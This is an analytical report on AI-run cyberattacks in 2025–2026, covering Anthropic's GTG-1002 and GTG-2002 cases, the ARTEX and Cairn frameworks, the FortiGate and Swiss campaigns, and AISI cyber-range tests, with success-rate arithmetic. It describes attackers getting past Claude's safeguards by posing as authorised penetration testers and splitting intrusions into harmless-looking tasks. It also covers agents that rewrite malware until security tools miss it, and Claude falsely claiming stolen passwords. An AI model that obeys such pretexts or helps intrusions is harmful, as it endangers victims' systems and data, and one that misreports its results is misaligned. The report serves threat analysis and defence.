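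Claude scanned thousands of remote-access gateways. During the intrusions, it identified important servers, extracted passwords, and helped raise privileges and move through the network. It also rewrote a tool that Windows's security software had blocked. It then sorted the stolen files, worked out how much to demand based on the victims' finances, and wrote each victim a separate ransom note.

The criminal gave Claude a file of standing instructions, with preferred methods, guidance on prioritising targets and a false claim that the work was authorised security testing. Anthropic says Claude still made tactical and strategic decisions, such as how to get into a network and which data to take. In November the company said humans were "very much in the loop" in the same operation. Both descriptions could be true, but they make it hard to tell how much the criminal decided.

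Scanning largely determined who the victims were, so they had weaknesses that Claude could find. Anthropic doesn't report how many attempts failed, so the success rate is unknown. It also doesn't say how many victims paid. The clearest result is how much one person did. By comparison, US prosecutors attribute about three intrusions a month to Thalha Jubair and other members of Scattered Spider, though that group targeted large companies and had to deceive their staff.

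In some of the intrusions, Claude got well beyond a foothold and into systems that manage a whole organisation's accounts. The stolen data included export-controlled documents, and one of the victims was a defence contractor. But Anthropic doesn't describe the victims' defences, so the case can't show how Claude would have done against a hardened target.

### Thirty chosen targets

The espionage group, GTG-1002, chose its targets in advance. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), this Chinese state-sponsored group attacked roughly 30 organisations in September 2025, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025)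 puts the number at up to four and reports that the US government was not among the victims.

An operator first entered a target into a program the group had built. The program split the intrusion into small tasks and gave them to many copies of Claude. Each task looked harmless on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security companies testing their clients' defences.

Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for flaws and prepared an exploit, then waited for an operator to approve its use. Once inside, it collected passwords, tested them on other systems and searched databases for valuable information. People decided whether it could use the stolen passwords to move further into the target's systems and what data to take. In a shorter account, Anthropic estimates that each intrusion campaign needed perhaps four to six important human decisions.

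The full report gives two examples of how much time Claude and a person each spent. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, while a person spent five to twenty minutes on the task.

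The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so people had to check its results. Anthropic also found evidence that the group passed its continuing access to other teams after collecting the data it wanted, much as access brokers do with ransomware gangs. Anthropic's account doesn't cover those teams' work, which presumably included staying hidden for longer.

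### What Anthropic counted and what it estimated

| Finding about GTG-1002 | Basis |
|---|---|
| Roughly 30 targets | Count from the attackers' use of Claude |
| A handful of intrusions, up to four | Cases that Anthropic confirmed; there may have been others |
| AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work | Estimate from the pace, number and pattern of requests |
| One operator did the work of ten people | Anthropic's "preliminary estimate" |
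| The Chinese state sponsored the group | Judgement from its infrastructure, choice of targets and working hours |

The 80 to 90% figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't say how it measured a unit of work. Many rapid requests show that software was sending them, but one human decision about which network to enter may matter more than a thousand requests. In the two timed examples, people accounted for only about 4 or 5% of the time. Anthropic first claimed that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

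The percentage also leaves out the work of building the attack program. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called this the hardest part and said it took a lot of human work, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

The ten-person estimate comes from Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities. In sworn testimony published in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Graham supported it with the 80 to 90% figure, so the two are not independent evidence. If people do 10% of the work, each person can run ten times as many intrusions as before, and if they do 20%, five times as many.

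### A low hit rate and little human time

The attackers succeeded against four of 30 targets, or 13%. Even if the targets were a fair sample of similar organisations, with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 31%. Some of the failures may also have been unfinished attempts, because Anthropic detected the attackers within two weeks of their first confirmed attack and banned their accounts over the next ten days.

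Each successful intrusion probably took little human time. If each of the 30 targets needed four to six decisions, and each decision took two to twenty minutes, the operators spent 4 to 60 hours in total, or 1 to 15 hours for each of the four intrusions. Targets that resisted early would have needed fewer decisions, but checking Claude's false claims may have taken longer than in the examples.

Counting the time spent building the attack program could change this result. If building it took 1,000 hours (an invented figure), that would add 250 hours to each of the four intrusions. But the group could reuse the program on another 30 targets, so the attack scales in Herley's sense, which deep intrusions by people rarely do.

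The hit rate and the time saved don't show whether Claude was a good substitute for experts, because nobody knows how many of the same 30 organisations a human team would have got into. Suppose ten people working without AI for the same period would have got into 12. An attacker who needed one particular organisation would have had a 40% chance with that team but only 13% with Claude. If the team would have got into only one, Claude was both cheaper and better at getting into difficult targets.

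The labour saving also depends on who is counted. One operator carried out four intrusions, while a team of ten carried out 12, or 1.2 per person. But if three other people had spent the whole period building the attack program, the AI-run operation would have managed only one intrusion per person, slightly fewer than the human team.

It is also unclear how well defended the targets were, because Anthropic hasn't named the victims or said where Claude got in. Even a major company with excellent defences around its main systems may have a neglected server elsewhere. Still, the intrusions went beyond shallow footholds. In one, Claude mapped the victim's internal network and found its databases, so an AI available in 2025 could do at least some of the work of lateral movement in a real organisation.

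### What security researchers disputed

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the November report contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as internet addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files, that other organisations can look for in their own networks. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, an offensive security specialist who writes as djnn complained that Anthropic hadn't named the tools and that little in the report could be verified.

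Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. Graham told Congress that the recipients included other leading AI developers. Sharing the indicators may have helped these organisations defend themselves, but it doesn't let anyone else check Anthropic's account. MITRE ATT&CK's later catalogue entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, is not independent confirmation because it relies largely on Anthropic's own report.

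Beaumont also pointed out that the techniques were ordinary and that defenders already had ways to detect them. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) compares AI to Metasploit, a hacking toolkit that has been useful for decades without making attacks much more severe. Anthropic agrees that the tools were ordinary but is concerned because other groups could easily get them. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, similarly called the attacks trivial but the AI's ability to organise them frightening.

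Wilkes has the better argument about breadth. If ordinary tools can breach some large organisations, the main limit on such intrusions has been the number of people available to use the tools, and AI relaxes that limit. Beaumont's point matters more for depth, because ordinary tools are likely to set off alarms at a well-defended organisation. That could explain many of the failures, though Anthropic doesn't give reasons for them.

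Several experts doubted the autonomy figure. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, thought the operation was closer to advanced automation under human direction and that existing scripts could achieve similar savings. Jen Easterly, the former head of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said it was still unclear how often people had to intervene and which tasks AI had sped up.

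Klein accepted part of this, saying that the operation still needed a human operator. The share of the work done by people affects how many intrusions one person can run. If people did half the work instead of 10 to 20%, AI would only have doubled an operator's output, which would be useful to a spy agency but far less than a ten-person team could produce.

Others questioned the motives of Anthropic or the hackers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. The security researcher Daniel Card called the report a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, wondered why Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model and suggested they wanted to be noticed.

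Anthropic has an interest in making its models look powerful, and it campaigns for AI regulation. But the report also embarrassed the company, because it showed that attackers had got past Claude's safeguards. The critics gave good reasons to distrust the percentages but no evidence that the intrusions hadn't happened.

### More cases in 2026

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise. The rating measures how worrying an account's use of AI was, not whether an attack succeeded.

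Most of these attackers used Claude to prepare. 69% used it to help develop tools, mostly malware, but only 54 of the 832 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement. Guru and colleagues also found that GTG-1002 had used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk attackers. They attribute its top risk score mainly to how it linked the techniques. They say its victims included government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, but not what systems it reached there.

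Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes indicators of compromise for several of them, which answers part of Beaumont's objection. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they can't show how often AI-run attacks succeed. None of the hackers used Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, so the cases also don't show what the best AI could do.

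| Operation | Organisations targeted | Known successes | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002, 2025 | Unknown | At least 17 possibly affected | Organisations found largely by scanning |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | About 30 | Up to 4 | Large companies and government agencies |
| GTG-50029, 2026 | 42 | At least 14 | Political parties, media, think tanks and their suppliers |
| GTG-10007, 2026 | About 50 | 3 described | Companies, schools and government agencies |
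| GTG-20006, 2026 | More than 20 | Email stolen from at least 8 | Governments, diplomats and defence companies |
| GTG-50020, 2026 | About 30 in one campaign | Unknown | AI companies |

A few people can clearly do more work than before. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys. An affiliate broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. The same affiliate collected over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

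#### Better results against easier targets

GTG-50029, a single French-speaking hacktivist, got into at least 14 of 42 targets, or 33%. This is well above GTG-1002's 13%, but a political party's website is usually easier to enter than a major technology company. The hacktivist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented WordPress flaw, which worked on at least four sites. The higher rate could come from better AI, easier targets or the WordPress flaw, and the report doesn't separate their effects.

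GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, used Claude to search for flaws in firewalls and similar devices. One automated process produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group targeted roughly 50 organisations, and Anthropic describes successful thefts or intrusions at three: an education technology company, a retailer and a Southeast Asian government agency. There may have been more, but finding flaws evidently didn't give the group easy access to all its targets.

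#### Stronger targets, with experts in charge

GTG-20006 had the most notable victims. Anthropic links this Russian espionage operation to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the group behind the SolarWinds attack. The operation stole email from organisations including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute, and took a software development kit from a drone vision company. At a North African government technology authority, it started with stolen remote-access passwords, gained control of the central account server, and then took more than 300,000 national identity records.

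CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says that the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations. Anthropic's figure counts targets rather than victims, since it includes organisations that appeared only in the attackers' plans or initial scans. Some outside evidence for the operation comes from Microsoft, which had published its own report in July on a method the group used to reach people through hotel Wi-Fi.

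AI agents also tested the group's malware against security products and, if they detected it, kept changing it until it went undetected. This could reduce the chance of noticing an intruder early, which is the defence that matters most in Lohn's calculations. Changing the malware works against software that recognises known malware, but staff might still notice an account behaving strangely.

The Russian operators already belonged to a capable intelligence operation and chose each target themselves. Their successes show that AI can help experts do more, but not that it can replace them. Anthropic warns that how autonomously an AI acts is a separate matter from how much harm an attack does, because people directed every step of several of the most serious intrusions.

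#### One target that many attempts did not reach

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, tried to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The attacker first tricked an AI supplier's automated testing system into revealing its keys for several companies' models. Over about four days, the attacker then used this method on roughly 30 AI companies, with small changes for each.

The stolen keys gave the attacker free computing for further attacks, but the attacker tried more than a dozen routes to the unreleased model and none worked. Of these cases, this one comes closest to testing whether attacking many targets helps an attacker reach a specific one. But it is one failure by one criminal, and Anthropic is reporting on the protection of its own model. Anthropic also doesn't say how many of the 30 companies the attacker got into, so readers can't tell whether the attacker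 had many footholds that led nowhere or hardly any.

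## AI agents attacking whatever is exposed

In most of the operations that Anthropic described, people chose which organisations to break into. Early in 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal instead targeted a type of weakness and took over any FortiGate firewall that had it, regardless of the owner. These firewalls control traffic between an organisation's network and the internet, and staff often log in through them from outside. The campaign is the clearest test so far of what an attacker without much skill can achieve by attacking many targets.

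### Over 600 firewalls in 39 days

According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), an attacker took over more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18, 2026, or about 15 a day. Amazon's security staff attributed the campaign to one person or a small group, probably looking for money. The attacker scanned for administration pages open to the internet and tried common passwords on them, which worked where the owner had a weak password and required no second proof of identity. Amazon did not see the attacker exploit any flaw in the firewalls themselves.

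A firewall's stored settings can include a map of the internal network and the passwords that staff use to connect from outside. The attacker copied these settings, sorted them with scripts written with AI's help, and used the passwords to log in to the networks behind the firewalls. Some organisations apparently had several of these firewalls, so there were probably fewer than 600 victims.

In several organisations, the attacker gained control of Active Directory and copied the complete database of login details. At least one domain administrator's password was either weak or the same as one stored on the firewall. The attacker also targeted backup servers, a common step before deploying ransomware, though Amazon doesn't report any encrypted files or ransom demands.

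Better-maintained systems mostly withstood the attacks. In notes, the attacker recorded repeated failures against patched services, closed ports and machines that didn't have the targeted flaw, and described the key systems in one already breached network as "well-protected". After such failures, the attacker moved on to easier victims.

The attacker used at least two commercial AI services. The services wrote as many tools as one might expect from a well-funded team of programmers, and they drew up attack plans with expected success rates and times. Once, the attacker gave a service the full layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to reach more systems. The commands in the plans were technically accurate, but when a network differed from the plan, the attacker couldn't fix a failed exploit or find another route.

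Amazon rated the operation's scale "Broad" and its depth after a break-in "Shallow". The second rating may be slightly harsh, since buyers in the access market pay ten times more for control of a company's accounts, but the owners had made that control easy to get. Moving on after a failure is also weak evidence of inability, because it usually makes sense when there are many other targets. The notes are better evidence, because they record failures in networks where the attacker already had a foothold, and 600 footholds elsewhere did not help.

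### Free programs that run an attack

The FortiGate attacker had to carry information between chatbots, scripts and scanners. Later in the year, attackers could download attack frameworks that did this for them. These frameworks connect a language model to hacking tools so that AI agents can pursue a goal the user describes in a sentence or two. Security staff use the same frameworks for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

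A developer called Autumn-27 published one such framework, ARTEX, in July 2026. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert issued on November 13, says malicious use had begun by August. ARTEX doesn't include a language model, so users connect their own. Researchers examined some attackers' copies and found that most of these attackers had chosen Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, which showed no visible resistance when the user called the attack a penetration test. The developer withdrew ARTEX on October 8, but copies and a paid version stayed in circulation.

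The FBI found that ARTEX does best against systems that get little attention, such as supplier portals, the servers behind mobile apps, and old services that nobody has switched off. A large organisation can have hundreds of these. An agent that tries all of them is using breadth against a single organisation, and it needs to find only one weak system.

ARTEX attacks generate a lot of suspicious traffic, but some went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. As in Lohn's second model, attackers can make up for being easy to detect by moving quickly. Alarms in the first three hours don't help an organisation that takes two weeks to discover an intruder.

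Automatic defences don't have this problem. The FBI describes security software blocking attempts to reach domain controllers. But agents also listed the computers that lacked such software, and in some attacks they stole the secret key that a Windows network uses to issue logins.

### Two Chinese groups and ARTEX

A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 and links to the Chinese state attacked customers of ConnectWise, which supplies software to IT service firms. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes the group abusing application credentials, the logins that programs use, across customers' Microsoft 365 systems. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that ARTEX let the group "reach more than 2,250 tenants at 2,900 sign-in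 attempts per minute". A tenant is one customer's separate part of a cloud service. At that rate, the group could try every tenant once in about 47 seconds.

The FBI wrote in its alert that the attack "enabled access" to the 2,250 tenants. In a local news site's reprint of the alert, JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the same sentence mentions only attempted sign-ins, which fits Microsoft's wording better. Coker (2026) reported in *Microsoft* that Microsoft did see the attackers active in multiple customers' systems. The group could therefore have entered far fewer than 2,250 tenants.

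The figures are better for a second Chinese group, which the security firm CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda. Zorz (2026), in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*, reports that the group started using ARTEX on October 17 and attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over the next 11 days. Its targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies, and US defence and semiconductor companies. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group had worked inside nine organisations and installed a backdoor there.

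The success rate was under 5% (nine out of 200), compared with 13% for GTG-1002, though CrowdStrike may have missed some break-ins. The pace is more striking, at nine intrusions in 11 days, or about 25 a month, which is roughly eight times the rate prosecutors allege for Scattered Spider.

Some of these intrusions were deep. At a pharmaceutical company, an agent combined two flaws and worked its way up to an enterprise-wide administrator account. At a Greek government body, it forged an administrator's login, read people's email, found connection settings in one user's sent messages and used them to get into the internal network.

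But the Greek intrusion depended on material the operator supplied, including a 2022 copy of the mail server's directory, with secret keys that the organisation had apparently not changed since, and another key that the operator said came from a 2024 leak. Transcripts recovered by CrowdStrike also show the operator giving instructions at decision points. The agents saved an experienced espionage group a great deal of labour, but the group brought knowledge of the target that the agents would not have gained by making more attempts.

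In one intrusion, ARTEX's planning agents processed about 1.4 billion input tokens, which would cost $140 at an assumed price of $0.10 per million. The $140 excludes the operator's time and the models' output, but it suggests that the $200 assumed earlier for an AI to follow up an unused foothold is at least the right order of magnitude.

#### How widespread ARTEX is

ARTEX has many users, but the published figures count installations, not users. The FBI cites researchers who found over 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet in early November. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 panels between June 1 and November 24, of which 7,596 first appeared after the developer withdrew the program. The second count is probably larger partly because it covers almost six months. Some of the panels belong to researchers and security testers.

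Criminals also used ARTEX to steal personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. On December 5, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) extended the warning to AI attack frameworks in general and listed government and law enforcement among the targets. The FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean the AI in these tools, which often run on cheap commercial models. ThreatRoundup points out that the notice gives no count of incidents and that people still choose the targets.

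### Agents that take over after the break-in

The attackers in a smaller campaign divided the work in the opposite way from what the argument for breadth would suggest. They probably spoke Chinese, and they used a framework called CyberStrikeAI against educational institutions in several African and Latin American countries. Kaspersky found that they got in by hand through a database server, explored for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks.

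The attackers then installed a program that took orders from an AI agent running on their own server. The agent secured its access and examined the machine within two minutes, then spent about five hours mapping the network. A few days later, it took less than an hour to move to other machines, collect passwords and export a database. It gained control of domain administrator accounts within three to four days after the attackers installed the program.

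In the Cactus ransomware attack, the affiliate took 12 days to get from its first login to the final preparations for encryption. The two attacks had different aims and victims, so the comparison is rough. Still, an agent did the part of an intrusion that earlier evidence suggested requires scarce, well-paid skills. Kaspersky's findings don't show how the agent would have fared against a security team that was watching, though schools and universities often can't afford one.

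Another case shows why an AI-using attacker's successes shouldn't all be credited to the AI. Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack* describes a Chinese attacker who had DeepSeek select targets and attack them. Most of the systems were unreachable or didn't respond. DeepSeek identified three running a vulnerable version. Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, said this saved hundreds of hours of manual work, but DeepSeek's automatic attacks failed. Unit 42 confirmed data theft from three remote-access devices and control of 11 programming servers, but those totals combine the AI's attempts with the attacker's own.

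### From known weaknesses to new ones

Most of these attacks used weaknesses that system owners could have fixed. Good maintenance would give less protection if agents could also find unknown flaws themselves. Google reported one such case in May 2026, an AI-built zero-day exploit. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) explains that the exploit bypassed the second login check on a popular web-based tool for administering computers. Google had high confidence that a language model had helped because the code included long, teaching-style comments and an invented severity score.

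The flaw was a logic error in which the developer trusted something that should have been checked. A fuzzer would probably have missed it. But the exploit required a valid username and password, so the criminals would have needed stolen logins to use it.

In Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026), John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, explained that the criminals planned a mass attack because extortionists can't use a zero-day quietly for long. Their best option is to use it quickly and widely. There are no known victims, perhaps because Google found the exploit in time.

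Google also saw APT45, a North Korean group, send a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published flaws and test exploits for them. This builds up a stock of attacks that would be impractical to manage by hand. Later in the year, Google found an AI agent writing and launching exploits, Markovic reported. The agent, which ran on a server called exploit_agent, turned new patches into attacks without human help. Such an agent gives system owners less time to install a patch, but its exploits don't work on systems that are already patched.

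#### Cairn's day of failures

An operation that used Cairn, another open-source framework, is the best test of whether agents can get past the point where the FortiGate attacker gave up. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the operation began on September 8 and targeted universities in East Asia. The operator, who Amazon believes is linked to China, gave the agents a list of internet addresses and told them to "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on a machine.

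Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, reports that at one university the agents started with a database server that let anyone connect. They took 148 actions against it over 16 hours, including an attempt to exploit Log4Shell, and all failed. They then collected about 80 real usernames from staff directories, laboratory websites and research papers. For more than six hours they tried over 30,000 username and password combinations, which also failed.

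The agents then turned to an open-source program for labelling medical images with AI. A previously unreported flaw let them choose where on the server an uploaded file would go. Within about 11 minutes of starting to examine the program, they were writing files anywhere on the server, and in a later session they gained full control of the machine. They chose what to try next without instructions. The operator stepped in for only one session, to give them a connection into a second university that ran the same software and direct them to other machines there.

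This is a real advance on the FortiGate campaign, whose attacker could not find a new approach when the standard ones failed. It also supports Lohn's point about independent attempts. The 30,000 password guesses all depended on some account having a guessable password, so together they tested little more than one idea, and the attempt that worked used a different one. An agent's ability to keep producing different ideas matters more here than its ability to repeat one many times.

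The case is weaker evidence about hardened targets. If the university had had a 5% chance of catching each action, as in Lohn's example, the agents would have had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of completing their first 148 actions unnoticed, before guessing any passwords. A watchful organisation would probably have blocked them during that first day, although agents can come back from other addresses. The flaw was also a well-known type of mistake, in a specialised research program that few people had examined as closely as an operating system or a browser.

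### Careless attackers and silent failures

Amazon learned all this because the operator had left the Cairn server open to the internet without a password. Amazon had also found the FortiGate attacker's plans, notes and victims' data on an unprotected server. Attackers who make such mistakes are the ones investigators can study in detail. More careful groups may have better methods, so these cases could understate how deep AI-run attacks already go.

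The open servers record failed attacks, which is their one advantage as evidence. Most other reports begin with a victim. An organisation whose firewall blocks an AI agent may never know the agent was there, and it has little reason to tell anyone.

| Campaign, 2026 | Targets attacked | Known break-ins | Deepest known access |
|---|---|---|---|
| FortiGate, January–February | Unknown | Over 600 firewalls | Complete login databases of several organisations |
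| Cairn, September | Universities in East Asia | Two universities | Full control of a server |
| ARTEX, Storm-0940 | Over 2,250 tenants | Multiple; total unknown | Customers' Microsoft 365 systems |
| ARTEX, Vapor Panda, October | Over 200 organisations | Nine organisations | Administrator account for a whole company |
| CyberStrikeAI | Educational institutions | Unknown | Domain administrator accounts |

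Only Vapor Panda's row has usable figures for both targets and break-ins. The 600 firewalls in the FortiGate row could be a tenth or a thousandth of those the attacker tried, so we can't tell whether that attack was the biggest success, as it appears to be. The attackers got the deepest access when experienced people helped the agents or when the victims had weak defences.

### Five cases in Switzerland

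In November 2026, the Swiss National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the country's first attacks by AI agents. Its November 24 notice, *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, reported that the victims included operators of critical infrastructure in at least two sectors. In every attack known to the agency, the agents had got into the victim's systems. The Swiss news site Inside IT presented this as a "100%" success rate in the headline of *Cyberangriffe mit KI* (2026).

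Two days later, the agency's director, Florian Schütz, gave different figures to the public broadcaster SRF. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports five confirmed attacks, four of which succeeded. Three of the five were on critical infrastructure operators, and two of those succeeded.

The agency did not explain the change in either the notice or the interview. The simplest explanation is that it learned of a failed attack between the two dates, in which case both statements were true when it made them. All five reports had come in within days, so the count could easily have changed. Alternatively, the agency may have re-examined one of the attacks and decided that it had failed.

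The five cases are too few and too selectively reported to show how often AI agents get into the Swiss organisations they attack, so neither 100% nor 80% should be read as that rate. Even if the cases were a fair sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. The sample is almost certainly not fair, because the smaller companies in it came forward voluntarily. Suppose agents had attacked 1,000 organisations and got into four, and only one of the other 996 had noticed and reported the attack. The agency would have seen the same five cases, but the true success rate would have been 0.4%.

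The two successful attacks on infrastructure operators matter more than the percentage, because they show that these agents can get into such organisations. Switzerland counts electricity, drinking water and telecoms suppliers as critical infrastructure, but the agency hasn't named the victims and nobody has identified the attackers. It is also unknown how far inside the agents got. An intruder in a water company's office computers, for example, may still be unable to reach the systems that control its pumps. Schütz reported no major outages (Constantin, 2026, *Swiss cyber chief*).

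Other governments have seen the same kind of attack. Italy's national incident response team reported that in cases it observed directly, AI agents broke into many systems within a few hours. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Some caused downtime, and others gave attackers a foothold. The weaknesses it lists are old ones, such as default passwords and passwords left in published code.

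Schütz made a similar point to reassure Swiss companies: AI agents "cannot get into a system" that has no flaw. That is true, but the university that Cairn's agents entered could not have known about its flaw.

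## Many agents against one defended target

Most attackers in those campaigns could leave a target that resisted and try another. An attacker who is after one particular organisation can't switch, but could send thousands of agents against it. That helps only if the agents can get further together than one could alone. Controlled tests are a good place to start because the researchers see every failure.

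### Simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where an AI agent must carry out a whole attack without human help. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

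The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts per version, the rise from three to six could be luck. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. In both ranges the agent started with a foothold in the network, and nobody was defending it.

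The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

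Twelve successes in twelve attempts suggest a true success rate of at least 74% under the same conditions. But those conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and no security team was watching. The result shows that one agent can now get through a fairly well-secured network on its own, but not that it could do so undetected.

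### What a larger budget buys

A token budget limits how much a model can read and write during one run. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run in its earlier range tests and expected results to keep improving beyond that. Recent models gained the most from larger budgets. If computing could replace skill, we would expect weaker models to catch up instead as their budgets grew.

Token budgets also affect reliability. In AISI's separate set of shorter tasks, the six longest would each take an expert more than eight hours. GPT-5.5 always solved five of these six with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and always solved all six without the limit.

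One long run can get further into an attack than many short runs that use the same total number of tokens. A hundred million tokens is enough for 40 runs of 2.5 million tokens each. If every short run starts from the beginning and runs out of tokens at step ten, the attacker never reaches step eleven. A single long run can go on to step eleven because it keeps what it has learned.

Real attackers may already use more tokens than these tests allowed. The planning agents in one ARTEX intrusion used about 14 times AISI's limit, though the two figures may be based on different ways of counting tokens.

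### One success and reliable success

A model that completes a cyber range in 3 of 10 attempts has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten more, if the attempts are independent. For an attacker whose failures go unnoticed, that is nearly as good as a model that always succeeds. Against a real organisation, a failed attempt may alert somebody who then closes the way in.

Suppose each run succeeds with probability p. Defenders notice a failed run with probability d and then shut out all later runs, but they don't notice a successful one in time. An attacker who makes one run after another eventually succeeds with probability:

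p / (p + (1 − p)d)

The last column of the table assumes that defenders notice half of the failed runs.

| Success rate of each run | At least one success in ten unnoticed runs | Eventual success if defenders notice half the failures |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 26% | 6% |
| 30% | 97% | 46% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 95% |

With unlimited unnoticed runs, all three attackers would eventually get in. Once defenders notice failures, the reliability of each run matters far more than the number of runs the attacker can launch. An attacker can partly avoid this by starting all the runs at once, before defenders react, but hundreds of simultaneous intrusions are easier to notice.

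Small differences in skill add up over a long intrusion. If the 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard, an agent that completed it 30% of the time would get past each step about 96.3% of the time, and an agent that completed it 60% of the time would get past each step about 98.4% of the time. Over 100 such steps, the weaker agent would finish in 2% of runs and the better one in 20%.

Published scores often mix up the two kinds of success. ExploitGym tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* says the strongest models solve roughly 10 to 20% of tasks on tests of this kind. OpenAI found that, over many attempts by many models, 700 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (78%) had been solved at least once. OpenAI's figure includes newer models, but much of the gap could come from counting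 a task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

### Agents and professionals on a live network

A simulated network contains only what its designers put there. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) instead used a large university's computer science networks, with about 8,000 machines. They paid ten professional testers $2,000 each to spend at least ten hours looking for vulnerabilities, and gave the same job to several AI systems. The testers and the AI systems all started with a student's account.

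The researchers had themselves built one of the systems, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model divides the work among other agents, up to eight at once in these tests, and a separate component checks their findings. The better of its two versions came second overall, with nine valid findings out of 11 submitted, while the winning tester submitted 13, all valid. ARTEMIS scored higher than the winner for the severity of its findings but much lower for their technical complexity (41 points against 67).

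How the agents were organised made a large difference here. The other version of ARTEMIS, which ran entirely on GPT-5, beat half of the professionals. The same model beat only two when it ran in OpenAI's Codex, and none in a simpler framework called CyAgent. On the Cybench tasks, which each involve a single small target, GPT-5 did about equally well in ARTEMIS and CyAgent. A system for dividing up work and keeping notes apparently helps on a large network, even if it adds no hacking knowledge.

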